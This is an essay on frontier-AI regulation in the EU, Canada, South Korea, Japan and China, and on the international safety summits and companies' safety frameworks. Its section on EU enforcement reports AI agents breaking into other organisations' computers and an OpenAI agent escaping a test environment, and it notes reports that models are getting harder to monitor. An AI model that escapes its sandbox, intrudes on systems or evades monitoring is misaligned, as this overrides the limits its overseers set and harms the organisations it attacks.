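The companies' nationality does not fully explain the choice either. Mistral's importance to France was enough to put the frontier duties at risk in 2023, when the company was a few months old. By late 2025 Mistral had signed the code, and the duties had been in force for three months. Pausing them would have released companies from commitments they had just made, whereas the high-risk duties had not yet started. The alarming incidents of 2026 came too late to explain the Commission's choice, although Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos hacking model in April may have discouraged legislators from reopening the question.

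The difficulty of amending a law cannot explain the difference, since both parts were equally hard to amend. Legislators needed less than eight months to change the high-risk dates. But the procedure helps explain why so much of the Act survived. Trump cancelled Biden's order with a signature, and British ministers dropped their bill without a vote. The Commission had to persuade Parliament and a majority of governments, and they restored one duty and added a ban.

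American trade threats explain the outcome least well. In April 2025 the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code of practice, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. In November, five days after the Commission published its proposal, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in those rules. Most of this pressure concerned digital taxes and the EU's laws on large online platforms. The AI Act's frontier duties would have been the obvious concession to American pressure, because they fall mainly on American companies, but the Commission kept them and delayed the duties that worried European industry.

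Late standards probably justified some delay. The competitiveness argument turned what could have been a temporary fix into a broader reduction in duties, and it worked mostly through domestic complaints about cost. European companies had asked for relief from both parts of the law but received it only for the part that was not ready, which also affected far more of them.

### Enforcement since August 2026

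A government can also weaken a law without a vote, by not enforcing it. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission notice about its new powers, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers the Commission's first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where talking is not enough.

The AI Office soon used those powers. On 24 August, it sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for frontier developers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Virkkunen later said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

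The first difficult cases concern the AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that broke into other organisations' computers in the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the Commission documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

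These cases may expose a gap in the Act, which generally exempts research and testing before a model's release. OpenAI's agent escaped from a test environment, so lawyers dispute whether the Act covers what happened. The Commission can reply that, under the Act's preamble, developers should manage systemic risks over a model's whole life. If the exemption applies, European law will be weakest at the stage where a dangerous ability first appears. Legislators wrote the exemption into the original Act to protect research, so the gap predates the 2026 amendment.

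American pressure could matter more at this stage than it did in the legislature. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office still sent its requests for information a month later. But these requests provoke Washington less than a fine or a recall would, and in late November the Commission was still gathering information.

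*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, because of the economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries did not follow. The Commission has postponed some bank capital rules for similar reasons. Von der Leyen has nevertheless become more cautious about frontier AI, and in September she called for pacing the most advanced models (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

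The AI Office's size is a more immediate limit. Soares reports that it has 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no law to enforce, has more than 100 technical specialists. According to Lawfare, the policy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

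Small teams have to rely on what companies tell them. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and other groups warned EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They called for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has requested 38 more posts for the AI Office, subject to the EU's 2027 budget.

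## Canada, South Korea and Japan: safety rules and the fear of depending on others

The European Union could keep its legal obligations on foreign AI developers partly because few companies want to give up a market of 450 million people. Canada has about 41 million people, South Korea 52 million and Japan 123 million, and all three rely heavily on models from a few American and Chinese companies. Their governments have put more effort into reducing that dependence than into frontier safety rules. Only South Korea has passed a law with obligations aimed at the most capable models, and it postponed the fines.

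### The fear of dependence

Countries that must accept the prices set by foreign AI suppliers worry as much about access as about price. *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which the government published on 4 June 2026, warns that reliance on foreign models can create "potential points of leverage", especially in government and defence. Eight days later the United States barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models.

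Leicht (2026) argued in *The Moonshot* that Washington acted for domestic cybersecurity reasons and that other countries lost access as "mere collateral damage". If Leicht is right, no concession could have prevented the ban, because Washington had not asked its allies for anything.

Brookings notes that the American AI industry also depends on Europe, Japan and South Korea for memory chips, chipmaking machines and materials. But a government that cut off memory chips over a dispute about a chatbot would hurt its own exporters, and its customers might look for other suppliers after the first threat.

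### Four strategies and their effect on safety rules

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends four ways to gain some control: specialise, align, share or hedge. The paper is about influence and access, but each strategy also affects how strictly a country can regulate.

A country that specialises makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands has through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. It could use that position to demand safety tests, but most governments would probably ask for something else first. Chatham House advises governments to trade such strengths for guaranteed long-term access to advanced models, which would leave them with less leverage on safety.

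Aligning means committing to one superpower's technology in return for preferential treatment. The United Arab Emirates did this when it joined Stargate, an American data-centre project, and offered capital and energy in exchange for chips and models. The aligned country's safety rules then tend to follow that superpower's. In 2025 this meant fewer rules, and since June 2026 it has meant some testing for hacking ability.

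Alignment with Washington may also restrict joint action with other countries. Japan and South Korea belong to Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, that would bar recipients from combining Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The letter's main target was a Chinese-led organisation, and Reuters could not establish whether officials would send it. Its wording might still cover an independent testing body run by middle powers.

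Sharing is the strategy most favourable to safety. Countries that pool their purchasing and harmonise their rules can offer a developer one large market on one set of conditions, so a developer that refuses the conditions loses a lot of business. Canada and Germany took a step in this direction in February 2026 with a Sovereign Technology Alliance, which plans common evaluation standards as well as shared computing and research. However, a superpower can weaken such a group by offering one member a better deal to leave.

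Chatham House uses Japan as its example of hedging, which means buying from several suppliers and building a few systems at home. A ministry that can switch suppliers can more easily reject a model that fails a test, and it needs skilled evaluators to compare models. But hedging often relies on open-weight models, which nobody can recall once a dangerous flaw is found. A government that wants as many suppliers as possible also has a reason to keep its entry conditions lenient.

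### Bargaining for imports or building a frontier model

In *A Roadmap For AI Middle Powers*, Leicht recommends a version of specialisation in which countries find the bottlenecks that remain when intelligence becomes cheap, such as robotics, factories and industrial data, and use them to bargain for models and computing power. A new drug designed by AI, for example, still needs trials and a production plant. He warns that AI companies may withhold products from a country where they earn little, especially if regulation makes it costly to operate there. On this view, strict rules are less risky for a middle power with valuable industries than for one that offers only a modest consumer market.

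Allied countries could instead stop importing and build a frontier model together, which Leicht estimates would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. Chips and data centres would take $275 billion to $300 billion of this, and staff about $65 billion. Another $80 billion would go to energy subsidies, payments to regions that host data centres and other measures to maintain public support. Buying existing AI companies and renting computing power until the new centres are ready would each cost about $25 billion. Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, and in a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed he said he expected the total to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay.

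He names the EU, Canada and Australia as likely founding members. He doubts that Japan, South Korea or Britain would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. He also concludes that the project will probably not happen, because no finance ministry is likely to borrow that much for something so speculative.

The effect of such a project on safety is uncertain. Governments that own a laboratory can order it to run tests without passing a law. But they would also have $500 billion at stake and a strong desire to catch up, so they would share the developers' reasons to hurry. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a new competitor close behind the leader shrinks the lead, which leaves the leader less room for safety. Under Leicht's design, senior officials would tell the laboratory about governments' firm limits, but would also warn governments when they came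 "too close to impeding progress".

### Canada's lapsed bill and the return of testing

The three countries' main AI bills treated developers very differently.

| | Canada's lapsed bill | South Korea's law | Japan's law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose systems of any size | Training of at least 10²⁶ operations, plus two other conditions | No special category |
| Main duty | Assess and reduce risks | Assess and reduce risks, and report to the ministry | Cooperate with government measures |
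| Maximum fine | C$10 million or 3% of global revenue for breaking the main duties | 30 million won (about $20,000) for ignoring an order | None |

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. The bill originally concerned "high-impact" uses of AI. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments that added duties for general-purpose systems, including tests of whether a developer's precautions worked. The amendments set no computing threshold, so they would have covered many ordinary models as well as frontier ones.

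The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament was suspended. Other bills, including one on cybersecurity, lapsed the same day (Fasken, 2025), which suggests that the timing of the suspension ended the AI bill more than any decision about AI. The bill was already in difficulty. The law firm Gowling WLG blames bundling it with a privacy law, which made agreement harder, and Mondaq's *The Demise of the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA)* criticises the lack of consultation before its introduction.

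Competitiveness better explains why the next government did not revive the bill. In his first speech as AI minister, in June 2025, Evan Solomon said Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation" (Karadeglija, 2025). He linked AI regulation to the country's "economic destiny" and said his own rules would focus on data protection and privacy. BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation* quotes his fear that other states "will leapfrog ahead of us on a competitive advantage". He also said the old bill was "not gone", but the government's later proposals did not include the frontier duties.

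Canada's 2026 strategy treats safety as a way to increase AI adoption. It aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12% to 60% by 2034 and argues that people will not use what they do not trust. It cites a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI. But it also reports that 78% of businesses not using AI see no benefit from it for their goods or services. Safety rules will not persuade a company that sees no use for AI, so increasing adoption is a weaker reason for regulation than ministers imply.

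The strategy also budgets much less for safety than for computing and business growth. It promises C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which the government founded in November 2024 to study risks and evaluate models, compared with C$700 million for affordable computing and C$500 million for a fund to help AI companies grow. The strategy commits Canada to work with frontier developers on cyber and national-security threats, but Cultural Policy Hub's *Canada’s National AI Strategy* points out that the strategy has no timetable for legislation and does not mention liability laws.

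In September 2026 Solomon promised a "regulator with teeth". According to *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator “with teeth”* (2026), it would oversee privacy and social media and could impose fines of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, the same maximum the lapsed bill set for its main duties. Those powers could apply to American AI companies that misuse personal data, but they would not require anyone to test whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

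For frontier models, Solomon instead asked other G7 governments to help set up a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, The Canadian Press reported in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared it with the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators. By 3 December, Solomon was calling the need for the board urgent, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*. Solomon had warned against too much regulation in 2025, but he was now asking for pre-release testing, a stronger measure than anything in the 2022 bill.

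### South Korea's law without fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and the law took effect on 22 January 2026. It supports the industry, for example by helping with data centres and training data, and sets duties to label AI-generated material and manage risks in sensitive uses such as hiring and health care.

Under Article 32, the developer of a frontier system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry. The government's decree applies this duty to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. To be covered, a system must also use the most advanced technology and be capable of widespread, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, officials told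 the Korean press that no existing model met all three conditions.

The penalties are weak even for models covered by the safety duty. A developer that neglects the duty can be fined only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The law covers foreign companies whose AI affects the Korean market, and those with worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won must appoint a local representative. For a company with exactly that revenue, the maximum fine of 30 million won is 0.003% of annual revenue. The EU's maximum fine for frontier developers is at least 3% of annual revenue.

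The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, so fines would not begin before late January 2027. During that period it would investigate only serious cases, such as those involving deaths. Officials said companies needed time to prepare, and a December 2025 survey by Startup Alliance, a Korean support group, supported this. Only 2% of the 101 AI start-ups surveyed had a compliance plan.

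But start-ups do not train models with 10²⁶ operations, so their difficulties were a poor reason to delay fines for the largest developers, which already had to do similar work for the EU. Those difficulties did give the ministry a reason to delay the labelling and sensitive-use rules, but it could have limited the grace period to small companies.

The competitiveness argument helped pass the law as well as soften it. Ministers presented the law as a foundation for making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers, and legislators could vote for industrial support and safety duties together. This gave supporters of the industry a reason to accept some regulation, whereas disputes over the privacy measures bundled into Canada's bill slowed it down.

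South Korea kept its safety institute, which opened in November 2024 and has a basis in the new law. The government is also paying domestic groups to develop their own models. According to ministry figures cited by Brookings, the country produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 for the United States and 35 for China. Korean models remain behind the best American and Chinese ones, so for now the frontier duty is more likely to apply to a foreign company than a domestic one.

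### Japan's choice of promotion

Japan considered firmer rules before it chose a law without penalties. In February 2024, a project team in the ruling Liberal Democratic Party drafted duties for developers of the largest models, including outside testing and reports to the government, with penalties for non-compliance. Because the government had not promised these rules, dropping them was a smaller retreat than Britain's.

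Japan's AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed in May 2025, set up an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and directs companies to cooperate with government measures. It contains no compulsory tests, computing threshold or fines. Officials may investigate cases in which AI has violated people's rights and then offer guidance. The government argued that Japan lagged in developing and using AI and that many of its people were anxious about the technology. Its stated aim was to make the country the most AI-friendly in the world. To deal with harm, the government relied on existing laws, such as those on crime, copyright and personal data.

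That approach can work when a company cares about its reputation. In January 2026 Japan's government asked X to stop its chatbot Grok from producing sexual images of real people, and the minister in charge, Kimi Onoda, threatened further action if the company did not improve. Guidance issued after a scandal is much less useful for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because officials need to know about that danger before the model's release.

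Japan has had an AI Safety Institute since February 2024, which gives it some ability to evaluate models but no right to require developers to provide them. In 2026 a larger effort was Noetra, a project to build Japanese models for robots and industry. Brookings reports that 44 companies and organisations have invested in it. Noetra's planned computing cluster will use about 27,500 American-designed Nvidia processors, so even a domestic model will leave Japan exposed to American export controls.

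### Why buyers might want more safety than sellers

A country that imports AI bears some of the risk but earns little of the profit. It should therefore want stricter rules than the country where the developer employs people and pays tax.

*AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a June 2026 workshop and found that debates on AI sovereignty rarely focus on catastrophic risk. Many governments regard such dangers as remote compared with concerns about jobs, dependence and access. They saw the loss of Anthropic's models mainly as evidence of an American "kill switch", although the US government had acted because it considered the models dangerous.

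Small buyers also have a reason not to legislate because developers usually sell the same model in Toronto as in Paris. Canadians therefore benefit from European testing without paying for it or annoying a supplier. This could explain a weak national law even in a country that doesn't fear losing access. But relying on other governments' tests is risky if those tests are secret, voluntary or limited to hacking.

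The three cases give little support to a simple rule that dependence on foreign models weakens regulation. Canada and Japan have no binding duties for frontier AI, but South Korea, which also depends on foreign models, adopted some. Canada's position changed within 18 months while its dependence stayed much the same. Alarm about AI safety grew in the autumn of 2026, which seems to have made testing more attractive to a Canadian government that still wanted growth.

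The June ban also weakens the argument that lenient rules protect access. Users in the EU, which has a binding AI Act, lost Anthropic's models at the same time as users in Canada, which had no frontier law. Lenient rules may still persuade a company to release a product sooner, but they can't stop the company's own government from cutting off access.

Dependence could even lead to stronger rules if suppliers asked for them. The Stanford memo suggests that the United States could offer assured access to its best models in exchange for safety and security commitments. But according to the memo, few governments would probably trust such an offer, and countries with little to trade would have no way to make the United States honor it.

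Canada's proposed board would make it less risky for buyers to make demands of developers, since a developer is less likely to withhold a model from the whole G7 than from Canada alone. But the proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which cannot force its members to follow its recommendations. A technology board with the same limits could test only what developers agreed to submit, unless its members required the tests for products sold in their own markets.

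## China: what the rival has done about AI safety

Chinese policy only partly fits the claim that China is racing to build the most powerful AI and would exploit any delay elsewhere. Much of the competitiveness argument rests on that claim. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a government security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. But officials use the assessment mainly to control political content, and few of China's binding rules deal with severe risks from frontier models.

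### Registration, assessment and labels

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, wrote its AI rules one technology at a time. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes the first two sets. Rules from March 2022 cover the algorithms that choose what people see on apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. These rules led to a register where companies file details of their algorithms. Rules from January 2023 require labels on deepfakes and other synthetic media. After ChatGPT appeared, the regulator added measures on generative AI, which took effect on 15 August 2023.

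Under the 2023 measures, a service that could shape public opinion must undergo a security assessment and be registered before launch. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, called this a licensing requirement and said that no other country had one. Companies must also red-team their models to a set standard, according to *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024). Under the pass marks set in February 2024, a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

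China's generative AI measures require generated content to follow "Core Socialist Values" and avoid disrupting economic or social order, according to *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment (2024) traced the earlier rules on recommendations and deepfakes to the Communist Party's long-standing worries about online content. The generative AI measures also protect people through provisions on discrimination and intellectual property. But restricting political content, such as answers about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, does not necessarily remove a model's dangerous capabilities, such as writing malware.

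*Regulatory Markets* (2023) used China's rules to reject the argument that the West cannot regulate AI because China won't. This example answers the argument well for regulation in general but less well for frontier AI, because the rules mostly cover other problems. Still, they gave Chinese regulators several years of practice in dealing with developers and holding products back until they pass a test. Officials could therefore add a test of a model's hacking ability more easily than a government starting from nothing.

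### Severe risks and the missing AI law

China's main document on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025. It covers the misuse of AI to make weapons and the loss of human control, but it is guidance and carries no penalties. In January 2026, Xi Jinping told officials that China must not let AI "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules*.

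| Measure | Date | Binding? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Yes | Online content |
| Deepfakes | January 2023 | Yes | Online content and deception |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Yes, for public services | Political content, plus discrimination and intellectual property |
| Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025 | No | A wide range, including weapons and loss of control |
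| AI ethics review | April 2026 | Yes, on a trial basis | Ethics of research and development |

Ten government agencies issued the ethics measures, which build on a system in which institutions mainly review their own work, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. By July, China had also introduced rules or guidance on AI agents and on systems that imitate people, which Zhao described in *China's new AI rules* as a move from broad principles towards detailed, risk-based rules. The courts have been more cautious. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that the Supreme People's Court will hold a provider of generative AI software liable only if it was at fault, although developers of more autonomous systems owe a higher duty of care.

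A comprehensive AI law could turn some of the framework into binding duties. In 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, planned to send a draft to the National People's Congress, the national legislature. The congress included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* found that the government had still not published a draft. The legislature added an article to the Cybersecurity Law that directs the state to support AI innovation and strengthen risk prevention, but the article sets no detailed duties for companies.

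This looks like Britain's delay, except that China already had binding rules for public services. The delay may also be deliberate. In *Progressive AI regulation*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan (2026) defends China's practice of writing narrow rules quickly once a technology causes concrete problems. This method suits harms such as deepfake fraud, which appear early and often, but it works much less well for a catastrophic cyberattack, because regulators would want to act before the first one.

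### Strategic leniency

Chinese officials have also weakened AI rules for competitive reasons. The April 2023 draft of the generative AI measures would have required developers to ensure the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, a standard that Singer and Sheehan call effectively impossible. Scholars published proposed changes, and Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version, issued in July, softened these requirements. *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024) notes that it also left out systems the public does not use, including those in health care, public administration and factories. A Chinese developer can therefore train a powerful model and use it internally without the assessment.

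Fear of falling behind was only one reason for the changes. Any competent redraft would have dropped an impossible standard, and the government badly needed economic growth, with youth unemployment at 21.3% in June 2023. Poor drafting is a less likely explanation for the narrower scope. *Securing the Future of GenAI* describes the final text as a balance between censorship and the pursuit of AI leadership.

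Angela Zhang argues that this leniency is a strategy. In Zhang's account, China's AI laws give the public little protection, and the government uses them mainly to show companies and local officials that it wants the industry to grow. The state also invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products, so it has little desire to restrain them. Lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but regulation could fall behind the technology and allow accidents or even disasters.

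Zhang does not expect the leniency to last. The Decoder's *China's lax AI regulation is a strategic move to bolster domestic tech* summarises a three-phase pattern in which officials leave an industry alone, suddenly crack down and then relax again. Alibaba, for example, grew under light regulation before antitrust officials fined it $2.8 billion.

Zhang also thinks American restrictions on chip exports intensified the rivalry, which reduced the Chinese government's incentive to regulate strictly. If so, a policy meant to keep the United States ahead helped produce the lax Chinese rules that opponents of American regulation cite.

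Singer and Sheehan describe a similar cycle, in which China's leaders loosen control when they feel technologically behind and tighten it when they feel strong. By that pattern, the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 should have led to stricter rules, but a weak economy created pressure to loosen them. In 2026 officials wrote new rules on ethics and human-like AI, but in August the internet regulator also issued a plan to help Chinese AI companies compete abroad, according to the consultancy Trivium China. Having that job may make the regulator reluctant to delay a promising product.

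### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Officials treat different kinds of AI technology and access very differently.

| Proposed treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Export prohibited | AI that generates and alters malicious code; models trained on core national data; high-performance agents for defence or critical infrastructure |
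| Licence required | The most advanced large models; AI that helps find software flaws; some AI chip designs |
| Automatic licence | New open-source releases; Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad |
| No control | Access through websites, apps and programming interfaces; small versions on users' devices; technology already public |

According to Rong Zhihui (2026) in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, China's draft rules would require a licence to send a large model's technology abroad if the model took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Biden's executive order and California's SB 53 use the same figure for training operations, and in California developers whose models reach it must publish safety information. The Chinese draft does not require anyone to test the model.

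Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the size limit, but their open versions are exempt because anyone can already download them. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 also exceeds the limit but is not exempt, because Baidu keeps the weights private.

China's commerce ministry gave safety as its first reason for the export controls. A spokesman said they would keep dangerous hacking tools from non-state groups and keep AI under human control, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report from the state news agency Xinhua (Xie and Huang, 2026). The ministry's second reason was to encourage open-source development. It also said the controls did not target any country.

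Keeping valuable technology in China was probably at least as important. Analysts quoted in the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said the changes would prevent the outflow of core technologies. Rong connects the changes to Manus, an AI agent company that moved its headquarters from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese officials blocked the sale in April 2026. The October announcement by China's commerce ministry (2026) directly covers such deals by requiring companies to register before a foreign owner takes control of listed technology. This requirement began immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect.

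The two stated aims also conflict. A criminal group does not need a licence to download an open model, so officials worried mainly about misuse would examine open models before release. The draft instead gives these models almost immediate approval. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October. Open release wins Chinese companies users abroad, and that commercial advantage seems to have limited a safety measure in this case. The ban on exporting AI that writes malicious code is more clearly about a frontier risk.

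### Is there a race?

*The AI Race Isn't Real*, by law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), argues that "race" is misleading because AI has no finish line. It contends that a country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival, and that any smaller lead disappears as knowledge spreads. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first model to work through problems step by step. DeepSeek matched the approach four months later. Chinese companies also learn through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models in more than 16 million exchanges.

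Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to market gains much, since customers can easily switch between models. They accept that some technological leads last for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-printing machines. But these leads depend on factories and manufacturing experience, which are much harder to copy than an algorithm.

A different objection is that China is competing over deployment. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) argue in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* that its government puts deployment first. China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and had 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. Klaassen and McDonald consider widespread use of a good model more valuable than a slightly better model, and like Dorsey, they expect widespread use to depend on public trust.

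China is strong in deployment, but its companies are still competing at the frontier. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, 2026) describes them as fast followers that trail American developers by months at a fraction of the cost. They have also been trying to build their own versions of Anthropic's Mythos hacking model and finding ways around American chip controls, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters report. By October DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranked among the world's ten best models, and its weights were free to download.

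China and the US also compete in military AI. China's draft ban on exporting advanced defence agents shows that its officials expect such systems to matter, and the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has said that in military AI "speed wins". Even if the AI race has no finish line, either side can worry about being weaker in a war over Taiwan.

The two countries are competing hard, but the evidence for a single contest with a permanent winner is weak. The main exception would be AI that rapidly improves itself. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let a follower catch up. They may be right about the long run, but a few months of very fast improvement could give the leader a dangerous advantage before returns diminish.

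### Would safety rules lose it?

Even in a real race, a particular safety rule could have almost no effect on who wins, and China's record is some evidence of this. Its companies narrowed the gap even though they had to pass an assessment before public release, and Baidu once waited about six months for approval. But the assessment does not restrict internal use, so China's record is little evidence of how a rule that slowed training would affect the race.

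Pre-release testing, which delays release but not development, might even slow Chinese developers. They learned from o1 once it was public, and they can distill a model only if they have access to it. A month of US government testing would also delay when they could start copying.

Chinese open-weight models are a harder problem because, if one with Mythos-level hacking ability is posted on a public website, American rules for American developers won't stop anyone from using it. This strengthens the argument that dangers will arrive from abroad whatever one country does at home. Trump's July 2025 action plan argued for testing American models early because they preview what foreign models will soon be able to do. Chinese open-weight models strengthen that argument too, provided that China remains behind.

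The release of these models has pushed both governments towards restrictions. In July, Trivium China reported that Chinese officials were moving to limit the spread of open models abroad just as American officials were moving to limit their entry. These restrictions may protect each country's companies, but they do not make the models safer for people who already have them.

Only a rule that binds both countries would deal with the problem directly. Abiri notes that China, in its position paper on global AI governance, warns against any framework that might contain its progress, which suggests it would resist an enforceable ceiling. Chinese researchers have gone further than their government. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, they and Western colleagues agreed on five red lines, including one against AI that copies itself without human approval, according to China Focus' *AI Governance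 Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

Official cooperation has been narrower. The two governments have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear weapons, and in September 2026 they set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither step requires developers in either country to test their models.

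## The international summits: from shared safety pledges to national advantage

China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which governments warned that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Governments wrote much less about such dangers at the 2025 Paris summit and the 2026 New Delhi summit. They returned to the subject in November 2026 with the Paris Call, but neither China nor the United States signed it.

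| Text | Signers | Severe risks it mentions | Deadlines and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, hacking, biotechnology, loss of control | Another meeting in 2024; no thresholds |
| Seoul company commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks, which each company defines | Safety framework due by the next summit; companies set their own thresholds |
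| Paris statement, February 2025 | 61 countries and blocs, without the US and Britain | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| Delhi declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and Britain | None specific to frontier AI | None |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Nine governments and about ten companies | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | None |

### Bletchley and Seoul

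The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) commits its signatories to very little. They agreed to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach and left each country free to classify risks according to "national circumstances". A government that later prioritized growth therefore broke no specific promise.

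The arrangements around the declaration achieved more than the declaration itself. Britain launched its safety institute, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead an international report on the science of AI risk, as a minister told the UK Parliament. Full editions of that report appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. But by late April 2024, three of the four large developers that had agreed to pre-release tests had not yet given the institute access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

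Companies made more definite promises in Seoul, where sixteen of them, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu, agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would keep its models below that point. If a company could not keep a model below that point, it would not develop or deploy it. The companies chose their own thresholds and faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

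Governments had planned to settle risk thresholds at the French summit, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, but they did not do so.

### How far companies kept the Seoul promise

Before Seoul, only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs within about a week of the Paris summit's opening on 10 February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft.

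By December 2025 four more companies had joined the commitments, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Three of the six are Chinese. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

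METR found capability thresholds in nine of the 12 published frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six companies had all three: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. So 60% of signatories had published a framework by then, but only 30% had published the main elements of what they had agreed to. These counts do not show whether the companies followed their frameworks.

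Two of those six have since made their promises depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that such one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

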